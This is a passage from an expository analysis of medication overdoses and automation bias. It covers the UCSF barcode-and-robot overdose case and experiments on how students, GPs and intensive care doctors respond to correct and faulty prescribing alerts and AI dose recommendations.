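The order went through as 38½ tablets, which some accounts round to 39. In the English case, the junior doctor left a wrong number on the screen. Here the number was right but the unit was wrong, so rereading only the number would not have revealed the error. Neither doctor was deferring to a dose that the software had recommended. A rounding rule meant to guard against small discrepancies required a harmless order to be entered again, and the error was made in that second entry.

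When software reads milligrams as milligrams per kilogram, it multiplies the dose by the patient's weight in kilograms. A 70 kg adult would get 70 times the intended dose, but a 3 kg newborn would get only three times as much, which a nurse might well accept for a very sick baby. Pablo's order was absurd enough for someone to catch, but the same error would be harder to notice in the smallest patients.

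Staff also misread units on handwritten orders. *Medication Overdose*, on PSNet, a US government research agency's patient safety site, describes the case of Betsy Lehman, a newspaper columnist who died in 1994 after a fourfold overdose of the cancer drug cyclophosphamide. Her doctor had ordered 4 g per square metre of body surface "over four days", intending a quarter of that each day, but staff gave her the full amount on each of the four days. A computer that requires a unit removes that kind of ambiguity, but if it also fills in the unit, the prescriber may never think about it.

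### The alerts

The order triggered an alert for the doctor and then one for the pharmacist, and both ignored them. Wachter told Healthcare Informatics that the computers produced two million alerts a month. The pharmacist, called Benjamin Chan in the book, had to approve every order for the children's service before a nurse could act on it. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, the book's chapter about him, explains that teaching hospitals generally require this approval because their patients take many drugs that interact. Chan shared a room the size of a camper van with three other pharmacists, and alerts kept appearing for other patients' drugs.

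It is unclear whether Chan noticed the dose. Wachter's explanation is that people who see so many alerts stop paying attention to them, so Chan probably never registered the number. But Mark Graban, who interviewed Wachter for Lean Blog, remembered Wachter writing in his book that the pharmacist trusted the doctor and assumed the dose was part of a new research protocol. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) attributes a similar guess to the nurse, so Graban may have confused the two. Fewer and more distinctive alerts might have stopped Chan if he clicked past this one unread, but they would have helped less if he read it and explained it away.

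Pharmacists sometimes override alerts about doses that are plainly too high. *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case from the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a patient whose list of home medicines gave her dose of digoxin, a heart drug, as 0.0625 with no unit. A rehabilitation hospital later ordered 625 micrograms a day instead of 62. The pharmacist received a software warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose, but overrode it without calling the doctor, although hospital policy required a call.

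### The robot

In 2010, UCSF had installed a $7 million robot to pick tablets from the shelves and seal them in barcoded packages. The robot packed Pablo's tablets on about half a dozen plastic rings. Technicians only sorted the packages for delivery. Chan told Wachter, in a passage Carr quotes, that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work "because it's so accurate".

Here too, the robot packed exactly what the order specified, so a pharmacist who compared the packages with the order would have found no discrepancy. Someone who found the quantity strange could have caught the error. Wachter thinks this would have happened under the old process, because a technician pouring tablets from a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) similarly argues that a pharmacist counting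 out the tablets twenty years earlier would probably have questioned the order.

That seems likely, though nobody can know. UCSF still used the manual process for some orders. O'Reilly's *The Robot*, another chapter of the book, describes technicians in Chan's pharmacy reading labels and gathering tablets by hand. Whether a person handled a drug before it reached the nurse therefore depended partly on the order's route through the hospital.

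However, people do not always stop when they handle an absurd quantity of a drug. PSNet's *Looking for Meds in All the Wrong Places* recounts a case in which a nurse misread a correct electronic order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The correct dose needed four vials, but she took 32 from three dispensing machines and gave the whole amount. The patient died within minutes. She had made the mistake herself, without being misled by a robot or unit setting, and believed the patient needed that much. A technician filling Pablo's order, though, would have started with no such belief.

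### What the barcode confirmed

The nurse, called Brooke Levitt in the book, had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar floor. The dose looked too large to her. The World reports that she thought of asking the head nurse, saw that she was busy and decided against it. Levitt then scanned the first tablet, and the scanner showed a dose of 39 tablets. She wondered whether Pablo was in a research programme. She unwrapped the tablets and gave them to him in a cup, and he swallowed them all.

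Levitt told Wachter that she had known the order was odd but "the system around me kept giving me signals that it was right". She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already passed it, and she expected the scanner to settle any remaining doubt. Most of those signals carried no information about whether the dose suited Pablo:

| Automated step | What it did | What it could not test |
|---|---|---|
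| Order screen | Multiplied the number entered by the recorded weight | Whether the doctor meant mg or mg/kg |
| Dose alerts | Warned that the order was outside the usual limits | Whether the person closing the alert had read it |
| Robot | Packed the tablets listed in the order | Whether any patient should take that many |
| Barcode scan | Compared the tablet in the nurse's hand with the order | Whether the order was right |

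Only the alerts compared the order with an outside standard, a check that HSIB would call verification. They correctly identified the problem, but Levitt had no way of knowing that two people had dismissed them. She received an approved order and a sealed package, and the scanner confirmed that they matched.

Barcode scanning is useful because nurses sometimes pick up the wrong drug or go to the wrong patient. Wachter says he did not realise until he studied this case that at this stage "the barcode's job is to defend the order". The system did not flag the overdose. After the first tablet, which was the correct dose, it prompted Levitt for 38 more. If she had stopped after one, the record would have shown an incomplete dose.

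Suppose that before scanning, Levitt thought the order was as likely to be wrong as right. The tablets matched the order, so the scanner would accept them whether or not the order was wrong, and her doubt should have stayed at 50%. But if she believed the scanner would reject nine out of ten wrong doses, its acceptance would have reduced her doubt to about 9%. She could have reasoned sensibly from a false idea of what the scanner tested. A few minutes' instruction on what it compares might have corrected that idea, but urging her to be braver would not have.

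### How much of this was automation?

Carr reads the case as automation bias. He argues that the robot's official, sealed and barcoded package "pretty much guaranteed" that the nurse would reject her own doubts about the dose. Wachter makes a similar point more cautiously. He told The World that people defer to technology because they are used to it being right more often than they are, which he called "a real danger".

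Levitt's account supports part of this. She noticed that the dose was strange, so she had not lost her sense of a reasonable dose, and the scan seems to have ended her doubts. But she had already decided not to interrupt the head nurse, and she used the scanner instead of asking a colleague. Wachter adds that she did not want to look stupid and did not feel she had permission to stop the line. KevinMD also blames both the computer and a hospital culture that may have discouraged people from questioning authority. Levitt might have asked someone before scanning if she had been on her own ward with a free colleague nearby.

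The causes also affected different people. The unit setting misled the doctor, and without it there would have been no overdose to catch. Alert overload probably explains why the doctor and Chan continued with the order, but Levitt's problem was different because she saw the number clearly. Trust in the machine matters mainly in her case, and is hard to separate from her trust in the doctor and pharmacist who had approved the order. Wachter told Healthcare Informatics that in such accidents "It's never one thing, it's 10 things." He uses the Swiss cheese model, in which every safeguard has holes and harm occurs when the holes line up.

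One commenter on Rough Type objected that the story rested on a few errors and ignored the many that people make when they count tablets all day. Another blamed the designers for leaving out a simple check of the dose against the patient's size, apparently unaware that alerts had appeared. The first objection has some force, because one case cannot show whether robots and scanners prevent more overdoses than they let through. Carr replied that nobody was proposing to unplug the machines and that the question was how to divide the work between machines and people.

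Wachter agrees that computers have made care safer overall. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he says he does not want to slow their spread. He also thinks error statistics understate the harm computers do. In PSNet's *New Insights on Safety and Health IT*, he cites a study that attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. He says the people classifying errors may not blame the software when a clinician ignores an alert because she has already seen 57 others that day. They would also miss the effect of doctors and nurses working farther apart. A worried nurse could once tap the doctor on the shoulder, but the doctor may now be typing two floors away.

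### Aftermath

Pablo first complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Staff discovered the error only after he reported these symptoms. Some hours after taking the tablets, he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

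UCSF dismissed none of the staff involved. Its chief executive decided that the hospital should publish the case, and Pablo and his mother agreed to interviews. Wachter doubts that he would have received permission if Pablo had died, which suggests that the overdoses hospitals describe in this detail are not representative. This openness is the best-documented part of the hospital's response. Wachter also proposed changes to how hospitals buy and test software. He admired Boeing, where engineers watched pilots use a new cockpit for thousands of hours before it entered service, and wanted medical software companies to involve clinicians in design to a similar degree.

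By 2026 Wachter had become an advocate of medical AI, though he still worried that people would trust it too readily because it seems so human. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he recounts that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, asked whether it is fair to hold a physician responsible for missing an AI's mistake when it was right the last 20 times. Twenty correct answers in a row are statistically compatible with an error rate as high as 14%, so they are weaker evidence than they feel. Levitt had a much longer experience of barcode scans without a problem, but those scans had tested only whether the tablets matched the order.

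## Experiments with wrong prescribing alerts

Neither overdose shows what the staff would have done without the software. An experiment can isolate the software's effect by having the same people prescribe with working alerts, faulty alerts and no alerts.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on wrong prescribing alerts with 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. Their average age was 24. Most rated their knowledge of medicines as fair, and only seven had trained on an electronic prescribing system. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. For each patient, the student read a short history and a list of medicines and entered the prescriptions, much as a junior doctor does when admitting someone to hospital. One medicine on every list was dangerous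 for that patient as written, and the rest were safe. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

In three of the nine scenarios, the software warned only about the dangerous medicine, when the student entered it. In another three, it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the last three, it was switched off, and the students knew this. A student who saw an alert had to remove the medicine or type a reason for overriding the warning. The system gave easy access to a standard Australian drug reference. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed.

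Each set of three scenarios had one with three medicines, one with three medicines and an interruption, and one with eight medicines and a longer history. The interruption came while the student was reading drug information. To continue, the student had to find and remember three facts and use them to calculate a dose.

### Counting the errors

Lyell and colleagues counted an omission error when a student prescribed the dangerous medicine. A student who spotted a harmful dose and reduced it to a safe one made no error. They counted a commission error when a student left out a safe medicine that the patient needed because of a false alarm. The software never proposed a dose, so no student could accept a wrong one from it.

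For comparison, the researchers also counted how often students left out a safe medicine when no false alarm had appeared.

| Error | Scenario | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 3 medicines | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| | 3 medicines, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| | 8 medicines | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 3 medicines | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
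| | 3 medicines, interrupted | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| | 8 medicines | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Compared with scenarios without support, incorrect support raised omission errors by 24.5 to 33.3 percentage points and commission errors by 51.7 to 65.8 percentage points. With incorrect support, commission error rates ranged from 59.5% to 69.2%. The increase in commission errors is often quoted as 51.7% to 65.8%, which can be mistaken for the error rates.

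Two other figures from the experiment cause more confusion. Correct support reduced errors of all kinds, including the students' own typing slips, by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* gives these percentages as the error rates of accurate and inaccurate software, which would mean that students made errors more than half the time even when the alerts worked. The 86.6% is also somewhat inflated because that part of the analysis excluded students who never triggered the interruption, leaving 356 scenarios with incorrect support but only 324 without support. The increase per scenario was nearer 70%.

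### What the false alarms and missing alerts did

Without any support, the students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions, although they could look up every drug. Working alerts cut this to about one in twelve. The experiment is therefore good evidence for alerts as well as evidence of their danger. The benefit agrees with a review by Pallares and colleagues, cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, which found that electronic ordering and decision support reduced prescribing errors in hospitals.

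Sensitivity (d′) can be calculated by counting leaving out the dangerous medicine as a correct objection and leaving out the safe one as a needless objection. Over all the scenarios, students without support objected to 51% of the dangerous medicines and 7% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. With correct support, d′ rose to about 3.0. With incorrect support, they objected to 22% of the dangerous medicines and 64% of the safe ones, and d′ fell to about −1.1, which means that they objected to safe medicines more readily than to dangerous ones. These figures describe the students and the software together, because the students still had their knowledge of drugs but largely relied on the alerts instead.

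In about a third of cases with a false alarm, the prescribers still prescribed the safe medicine, commonly explaining that the reference listed no such problem. They also overrode some correct alerts, often on the grounds that the patient needed treatment for the condition or already took the drug, as in "patient usual dose". The nurses on Felicity's ward also had ready explanations for a dose that looked wrong.

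Neither interruptions nor longer lists made a detectable difference to either kind of error. This is weak evidence that distraction is harmless on a ward, because the half-finished order stayed on the screen, where students could see where to resume, and there was no time limit. The longer lists may not have been much harder than the shorter ones, since unsupported students missed almost the same share of dangerous medicines on both.

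### Who opened the drug reference

The system also logged which drug references each student opened and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used this log in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* to examine why students missed so much when the alerts failed. They excluded the interrupted scenarios, because the interruptions came while students were checking, and analysed the remaining 720.

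The first measure was whether students opened the reference page for the relevant medicine. They opened the page for the dangerous medicine in 47.1% of scenarios without support, 44.2% with correct support and 15.4% with incorrect support, which failed to flag it. The small difference between the first two figures could be chance. Students still checked medicines when the support was incorrect. They opened the page for the falsely flagged medicine in 48.9% of cases, about as often as they looked up the dangerous one without support.

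The second measure was the share of working time that students spent reading references, in scenarios where they opened at least one and the system recorded the time. It averaged 34% without support, 26.6% with incorrect support and 18.2% with correct support. Some of this reduction is intended, because prescribers who receive a correct alert know what to look for. But the students could not know in advance which scenarios had correct alerts.

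Checking went with fewer errors, though it was far from a guarantee:

| Students who | Missed the dangerous medicine, no support | Missed the dangerous medicine, incorrect support | Obeyed the false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| opened the relevant page | 35.4% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| did not open it | 57.5% | 82.8% | 82.8% |

The last two columns match by coincidence. They concern different medicines and different numbers of students.

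Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. That is reasonable, but the students chose whether to check, and those who did may have been more careful or may already have suspected something. Reduced checking also explains only part of the harm. If students with faulty support had opened the right page as often as unsupported students did, and had then made errors at the rates in the table, they would still have missed about 65% of the dangerous medicines. They actually missed 77%, while students without support missed 47%. On that rough calculation, opening the right page less often accounts for about two-fifths of the increase.

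The remaining errors are better evidence about judgement. Among students who did not open the page, 42.5% of those working without support avoided the dangerous medicine, compared with 17.2% of those with faulty support. Both groups came from the same 120 people, so a general lack of knowledge cannot easily explain the gap. Some of them probably knew enough to catch the error but took the absence of an alert as a reason not to think about it.

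Nearly half of the students who opened the page about a false alarm still left out the safe medicine. They may have skimmed past the relevant line, which researchers call "looking but not seeing", or read it and believed the alert anyway, against their instructions. In a separate analysis of the same experiment, summarised by Lyell and colleagues, students who made omission errors had put less mental effort into the task than those who avoided them. This suggests that students missed many of the errors because they did not see the relevant information. Effort did not differ in this way for commission errors, so some students who obeyed a false alarm may have weighed the evidence and deferred to the alert. The researchers did not ask students about each decision as they made it, so the experiment cannot show how many had doubts.

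### General practitioners given wrong advice

In an experiment that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published in 2014, 26 general practitioners used software that recommended a drug, dose and frequency instead of raising alerts. Each doctor answered before seeing the advice, which showed what they would have done alone for that patient, whereas Lyell's design could only compare averages across different scenarios.

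The doctors were right both times in 235 of the 520 cases and wrong both times in 190. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 68 cases (13.1%) and a right answer to a wrong one in 27, or about five improvements for every two new mistakes.

Despite these totals, the doctors were apparently not good at telling right advice from wrong. The advice was right 70% of the time, so it offered many more chances to improve an answer than to spoil one. The doctors began with a wrong answer in 258 cases, and about 181 of those should have come with correct advice. If all 68 improvements came from following that advice, the doctors accepted a valid correction 38% of the time. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice almost as often, roughly one time in three. Accuracy improved because the software was right more often than the doctors, who began with the right answer in only half the cases.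 Software that was right less often than they were would probably have made their answers less accurate.

Switching was more closely linked to doctors' uncertainty about their own answers. On a six-point scale, their confidence in their first answer averaged 3.76 for answers they later changed and 4.5 for the others. Doctors who said afterwards that they trusted this software changed more answers, as did those with less clinical experience. Neither group made significantly more harmful changes, but with only 27 harmful changes to analyse, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Four doctors called the software unreliable, yet each of them changed between two and four answers, and two of them abandoned a correct one.

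Goddard had trouble finding participants. A mailing company sent 3,005 invitations. Recipients opened 119 of them, and 23 people clicked through to the study. Most of the other participants came through personal contacts. She had planned to put some doctors under time pressure but had too few volunteers. The 26 who finished may have been unusually interested in prescribing software, and they could do the test when they had a free half-hour.

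### Wrong doses among the planted errors

Lyell's students faced four kinds of planted error. The counts below show how often they missed each kind.

| Planted error | Missed with no support | Missed with correct support | Missed with incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug for the patient | 57 | 7 | 116 |
| Wrong dose | 55 | 9 | 72 |
| Interaction between drugs | 28 | 7 | 60 |
| Same treatment prescribed twice | 19 | 5 | 29 |

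About 40 students saw each scenario at each level of support, so the 72 missed wrong doses must have come from at least two scenarios, and the other counts rule out more than three. Faulty support therefore increased missed wrong doses by very roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, probably about half the 29-point increase for all planted errors together, or less.

The most likely reason is that, without software, students missed between half and three-quarters of the wrong doses, so faulty alerts had fewer correct judgements to overturn. Correct alerts helped them a great deal. But there were only two or three scenarios, and different doses might have given a different result. Students also introduced 94 wrong doses themselves. Most of these errors were copying slips, which can happen without misplaced trust in a computer.

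About five of Goddard's 20 scenarios involved a wrong dose. In one, the software recommended 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day for a four-month-old baby weighing 6 kg, when the right dose was 125 mg. In another, it proposed 24 mg of betahistine six times a day for Ménière's disease, an inner-ear disorder. This was three times the correct daily amount, which is 16 mg three times a day. A third gave children's doses of painkillers for a 25-year-old woman. The acne and sore-throat scenarios each had a wrong dose as one incorrect answer and an unsuitable drug as another. Most of the remaining scenarios tested whether the doctor would notice a reason to avoid a drug, such as asthma, pregnancy or a peanut allergy, or would choose the wrong treatment.

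Each doctor received wrong advice in six randomly chosen scenarios, so the 26 doctors together saw wrong advice in a dose scenario only about 39 times. Goddard did not analyse those cases separately, and her marking was lenient about doses. She could mark an answer correct if it named the right drug without a dose, because the doctor could look the dose up. If the doctor then copied a wrong dose from the software, Goddard counted a change from right to wrong. Some of the harmful changes may therefore have come from doctors who had no dose in mind until the software supplied one. This resembles what happens when a system fills in a default dose, but the published totals do not show how often it happened.

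Both experiments thus give firmer evidence about deference to prescribing software in general than about dose judgement. Neither gave clinicians a dose already filled in and asked whether it suited the patient. Lyell's experiment is more informative about a missing dose warning, because the staff at Felicity's hospital who expected the system to warn them of an impossible dose were in much the same position as students whose software gave no warning about the dangerous medicine.

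### From the simulator to the ward

Practising clinicians know more about drugs than students, so they should miss fewer errors when an alert fails. It is less clear how much their experience protects them from the software's influence. Goddard's doctors had 16 years of clinical experience on average and still accepted bad advice about as readily as good advice. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the novices but were still badly misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the radiologists were responding to simulated advice, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. The same caution applies to both prescribing experiments.

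Simulation could bias the results in either direction. Some students may have checked less than they would in a hospital because no patient could come to harm. But the students also worked in a quiet setting with unlimited time and explicit instructions to double-check, which few junior doctors have on a busy ward.

The planted errors were far more common than errors are in practice. Every list contained one, and the software failed in half of the scenarios where it was switched on. People who expect frequent errors should object more readily, so clinicians who meet an error only once in several hundred orders might miss a larger share than the students did. Lyell and colleagues cite research outside medicine in which people became worse at noticing failures as automation became more reliable.

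Whether alerts do more good than harm also depends on how often they fail. If the students' behaviour stayed the same, support that worked in more than about 41% of scenarios would reduce the number of dangerous medicines prescribed, but it would have to work in about 96% to avoid making students leave out more safe medicines than they did unaided. An alert system can therefore prevent many overdoses and still cause patients to go without drugs they need. Both percentages assume that people would trust reliable software no more than the students trusted this system, which is doubtful.

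Each student took part in one session, which lasted a median of under three minutes for an uninterrupted short list and about five and a half for a long one. Goddard's doctors needed about half an hour for all 20 cases. Such sessions can show that software changes a decision within minutes, but not whether years of using it erode the ability to recognise a wrong dose. Researchers would have to test prescribers without the software, once before they began using it and again months or years later.

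## Experiments with unsafe doses in intensive care

Researchers at Imperial College London tested dose judgement more directly than the prescribing experiments did, by showing intensive care doctors a recommended dose that was either reasonable or dangerous and asking whether they would stop it. The simulated patients had sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and blood pressure often falls. Doctors raise the pressure with fluids given into a vein and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, usually noradrenaline (norepinephrine in the United States). Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much noradrenaline can raise the pressure enough to cause a stroke.

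### The simulated ward round

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues recruited 38 doctors for *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), just over half of whom had at least five years' experience in intensive care. Each doctor reviewed six patients in a simulated hospital bay, with a mannequin to examine, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. After assessing each patient, the doctors chose a fluid rate and a noradrenaline dose for the next hour, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's help.

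A screen then showed the doses recommended by an AI, with four kinds of explanation. The doctor said how far she agreed, chose both doses again, and said whether she would stop a machine if it were about to give the recommended doses automatically.

The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a real AI. They made it safe for four of each doctor's patients and unsafe for the other two, which gave 152 safe trials and 76 unsafe ones. The advice for each doctor's first patient was always safe, to build some trust. The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on past patients' records but that nobody had yet evaluated it on current patients.

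Unsafe advice meant an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments. In one scenario, the AI recommended a very large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. Doctors who tried out the scenarios beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*).

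### Which doses the doctors stopped

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). They would have let about 13 unsafe recommendations go ahead.

The abstract compares 92% of trials with unsafe advice to 29% of trials with safe advice, but the 29% includes only trials in which the doctor stopped the dose. The 92% also includes trials in which the doctor asked for senior help without stopping the dose. Festor and colleagues assume this help would most likely have led to the unsafe dose being rejected. Doctors asked for help in 36% of trials with safe advice, so the comparable figure for safe advice is between 36% and 65%, depending on how often doctors both stopped the dose and asked for help.

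A request for help is also weak evidence that the doctor had spotted an error, because doctors asked for help in 40% of trials before they had seen any advice, although the rate rose to 57% after unsafe advice. Doctors would have let through about 13 unsafe recommendations and asked for help with about seven of them, so they may have had some doubt in roughly half of these cases.

Junior doctors asked for help far more often than seniors (70% against 28%). The paper reports that juniors stopped unsafe advice 79% of the time and seniors 83%. These figures are slightly inconsistent with the overall rate of 83%, but even as reported, the difference between juniors and seniors could be due to chance.

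In one of each doctor's two unsafe scenarios, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. This was much better than on Felicity's ward, where colleagues' reassurance helped five wrong doses get through. But the doctors in the simulator had committed to stopping the dose before the nurse spoke, and the nurse could not tell them that a pharmacist and a haematologist had approved it.

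### How well they told unsafe doses from safe ones

The two stopping rates give an estimate of the doctors' sensitivity (d′) and their threshold for objecting (c), if stopping an unsafe dose counts as a correct objection and stopping a safe one as a needless objection:

d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.29) = 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.5

c = −½ [0.95 − 0.55] = −0.2

This calculation treats the 38 doctors as one person. They surely differed in how readily they objected, and pooling people with different thresholds usually makes d′ look too small. The calculation also assumes that the researchers labelled the doses correctly, and that the doctors' impressions of danger formed two bell curves of equal width, one for safe doses and one for unsafe doses. With this many trials, d′ could plausibly be from about 1.1 to 1.9, and the range would probably be wider if it allowed for each doctor contributing six trials.

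A value of 1.5 is not especially high for errors that the researchers had deliberately made extreme. The slightly negative threshold means that the doctors leaned towards stopping. They had little reason not to, since stopping in the simulator delayed no treatment and required no awkward telephone call.

### When unsafe advice is rare

Because a third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate, 59% of the doctors' stops were correct. That share would fall steeply if unsafe recommendations were rarer and the doctors behaved the same way.

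| Unsafe recommendations | Unsafe doses stopped, per 10,000 recommendations | Safe doses stopped, per 10,000 recommendations | Stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 2,767 | 1,933 | 59% |
| 1 in 50 | 166 | 2,842 | 5.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 2,871 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 2,897 | 0.3% |

An unsafe recommendation rate of 1 or 2 in 100 is realistic for this kind of software. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Clinician, a machine-learning system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. They defined four kinds of hazardous treatment and looked for them at nearly a million points in past patients' records. The AI Clinician recommended a hazardous treatment about 2.0% of the time, compared with about 2.2% for the doctors who had treated the patients.

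At 1 in 100, a doctor would make about 35 needless stops for each justified one. If she learned the outcome each time, she would usually find that the dose had been fine, and she would probably start to object less. Colleagues who took her calls might come to treat them much as the San Francisco staff treated their computer alerts.

If a doctor whose sensitivity (d′) is 1.5 raises her threshold until she stops only 1% of safe doses, she will catch only 21% of unsafe ones. Only about one in six of her stops will be correct. To catch 83% of unsafe doses and be right half the time she stops a dose, she would need a d′ of about 3.3, more than twice the doctors' estimated sensitivity.

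Doctors may be right to keep objecting as readily when unsafe doses are rare. In the simulator, they in effect stopped a dose when what they saw was at least three-quarters as likely with an unsafe dose as with a safe one. If 1 dose in 100 is unsafe, that threshold is correct when missing an unsafe dose is about 130 times as bad as stopping a safe one. This could well be true of a gross noradrenaline overdose if a needless stop means only a minute's rechecking. Nobody has run the simulation for long enough, or with unsafe advice rare enough, to see whether doctors do object less.

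### How far the advice moved their own doses

A doctor can reject a recommendation and still let it influence the dose she orders. Festor and colleagues measured this influence as the weight of advice, the measure that psychologists use for anchoring:

weight of advice = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

The formula fails if the recommendation equals the doctor's first dose, and gives erratic results if the two are very close. An average weight can also mislead, because the doctors changed at least one dose in only 46% of trials, so the average combines many zeros with some large changes.

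The weight clinicians gave to safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. This is less reassuring than the stopping rates, because the same weight moves a dose farther when the advice is more extreme. Noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. Fluid rates shifted by 80 ml an hour after safe advice and 40 after unsafe advice. The paper's phrase "reduced influence of unsafe recommendations" fits the fluid figures but not the noradrenaline ones.

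Nagendran and colleagues report that, among 19 of the same doctors, the final noradrenaline dose differed from the advice by an average of 0.04 when the advice was safe and 0.30 when it was unsafe. Adding the average shifts to these gaps suggests that the doctors moved about a fifth of the way towards the advice in both cases. The estimate is rough because it combines averages from the full group and half of it, but it shows how doctors could reject most unsafe advice and still end up with noticeably different noradrenaline doses.

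The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help. In one scenario, unsafe advice clearly shifted the group's noradrenaline doses, but there seemed to be no shift among doctors who had not asked for a second opinion. Some doctors who moved towards a dangerous dose apparently knew they were unsure of it.

### No single normal dose

Before they saw any advice, the doctors disagreed widely about what each patient needed. Their first fluid rates differed from the group's average for the same patient by a mean of 217 ml an hour. For comparison, the highest fluid dose category in the 2022 safety study was anything above 240 ml an hour. First noradrenaline doses typically differed from the average by 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

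This spread makes bad fluid advice hard to recognise. The doctors' final fluid rates were, if anything, slightly closer to the unsafe recommendations (155 ml an hour away on average) than to the safe ones (171 ml an hour). But their final noradrenaline doses were more than seven times as far from the unsafe advice as from the safe advice. The doctors may therefore have recognised much of the unsafe advice by its noradrenaline dose, and might have recognised less of it if only the fluid rate had been wrong.

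Poor knowledge alone does not explain the disagreement. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, the protocol for a 1,000-patient trial, notes that international guidelines support starting with 30 ml of fluid per kilogram (2.4 litres for an 80 kg adult) in septic shock, the form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. But the protocol describes the best approach as uncertain, and the trial was designed to compare a larger volume of fluid with less fluid and earlier vasopressors.

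Even treatment that experts define as hazardous can be common practice. These are the four definitions from the 2022 study, with the share of such situations in which the treating doctors had done what the definition warns against:

| Patient | Treatment defined as hazardous | How often doctors gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg (very low) | No vasopressor, and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
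| Mean blood pressure above 95 mmHg (high) | More than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the large veins | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of fluid already retained and high pressure in the large veins | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 37.4% |

Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The records may also lack something the doctors could see at the bedside. Either way, a rule based on a few measurements would have flagged what doctors did in more than half of the cases of very low blood pressure.

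In sepsis, the plausible dose range is so wide that a difference from the doctor's own dose is weak evidence of an error, whereas a paracetamol dose for a child that is far from the clinician's own calculation is almost certainly wrong. Some of the 44 "safe" recommendations that doctors stopped may therefore have been reasonable disagreements rather than false alarms, in which case the doctors' true sensitivity was higher than 1.5. The 2025 study found no significant link between how far a doctor's first dose was from the average and whether the doctor accepted unsafe advice.

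### Where the doctors looked

All the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, but only 19 doctors produced usable recordings. Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot. Fixations on the AI screen averaged 704 when the advice was safe and 962, or 37% more, when it was unsafe. The doctors had evidently noticed something odd, but they did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient any more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

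The clinicians had examined the patient only minutes earlier and had already chosen their own doses, so they could compare a grossly wrong recommendation with what they remembered. This makes it less worrying that they may not have been searching for the information that would show why the dose was wrong. Memory would be less help with a subtler error, such as the enoxaparin overdose in kidney failure.

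Unsafe advice did not seem to draw much extra attention to the explanations either. Software designers often hope that an explanation will expose bad advice. For example, if a program shows that it based a high dose on the previous day's blood pressure, the doctor can see the mistake and reject the dose. The average number of fixations on an explanation was 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, and chance could account for the difference. With only 19 doctors, though, the study was too small to rule out a real increase.

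A more basic problem with this part of the experiment was that the researchers showed the same explanations with each patient's safe and unsafe doses, to avoid adding another variable. Doctors therefore had little to gain from studying the explanations, which could hardly help them tell the two doses apart. The experiment cannot show whether an explanation that revealed a faulty step would have helped.

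### Explanations from a working system

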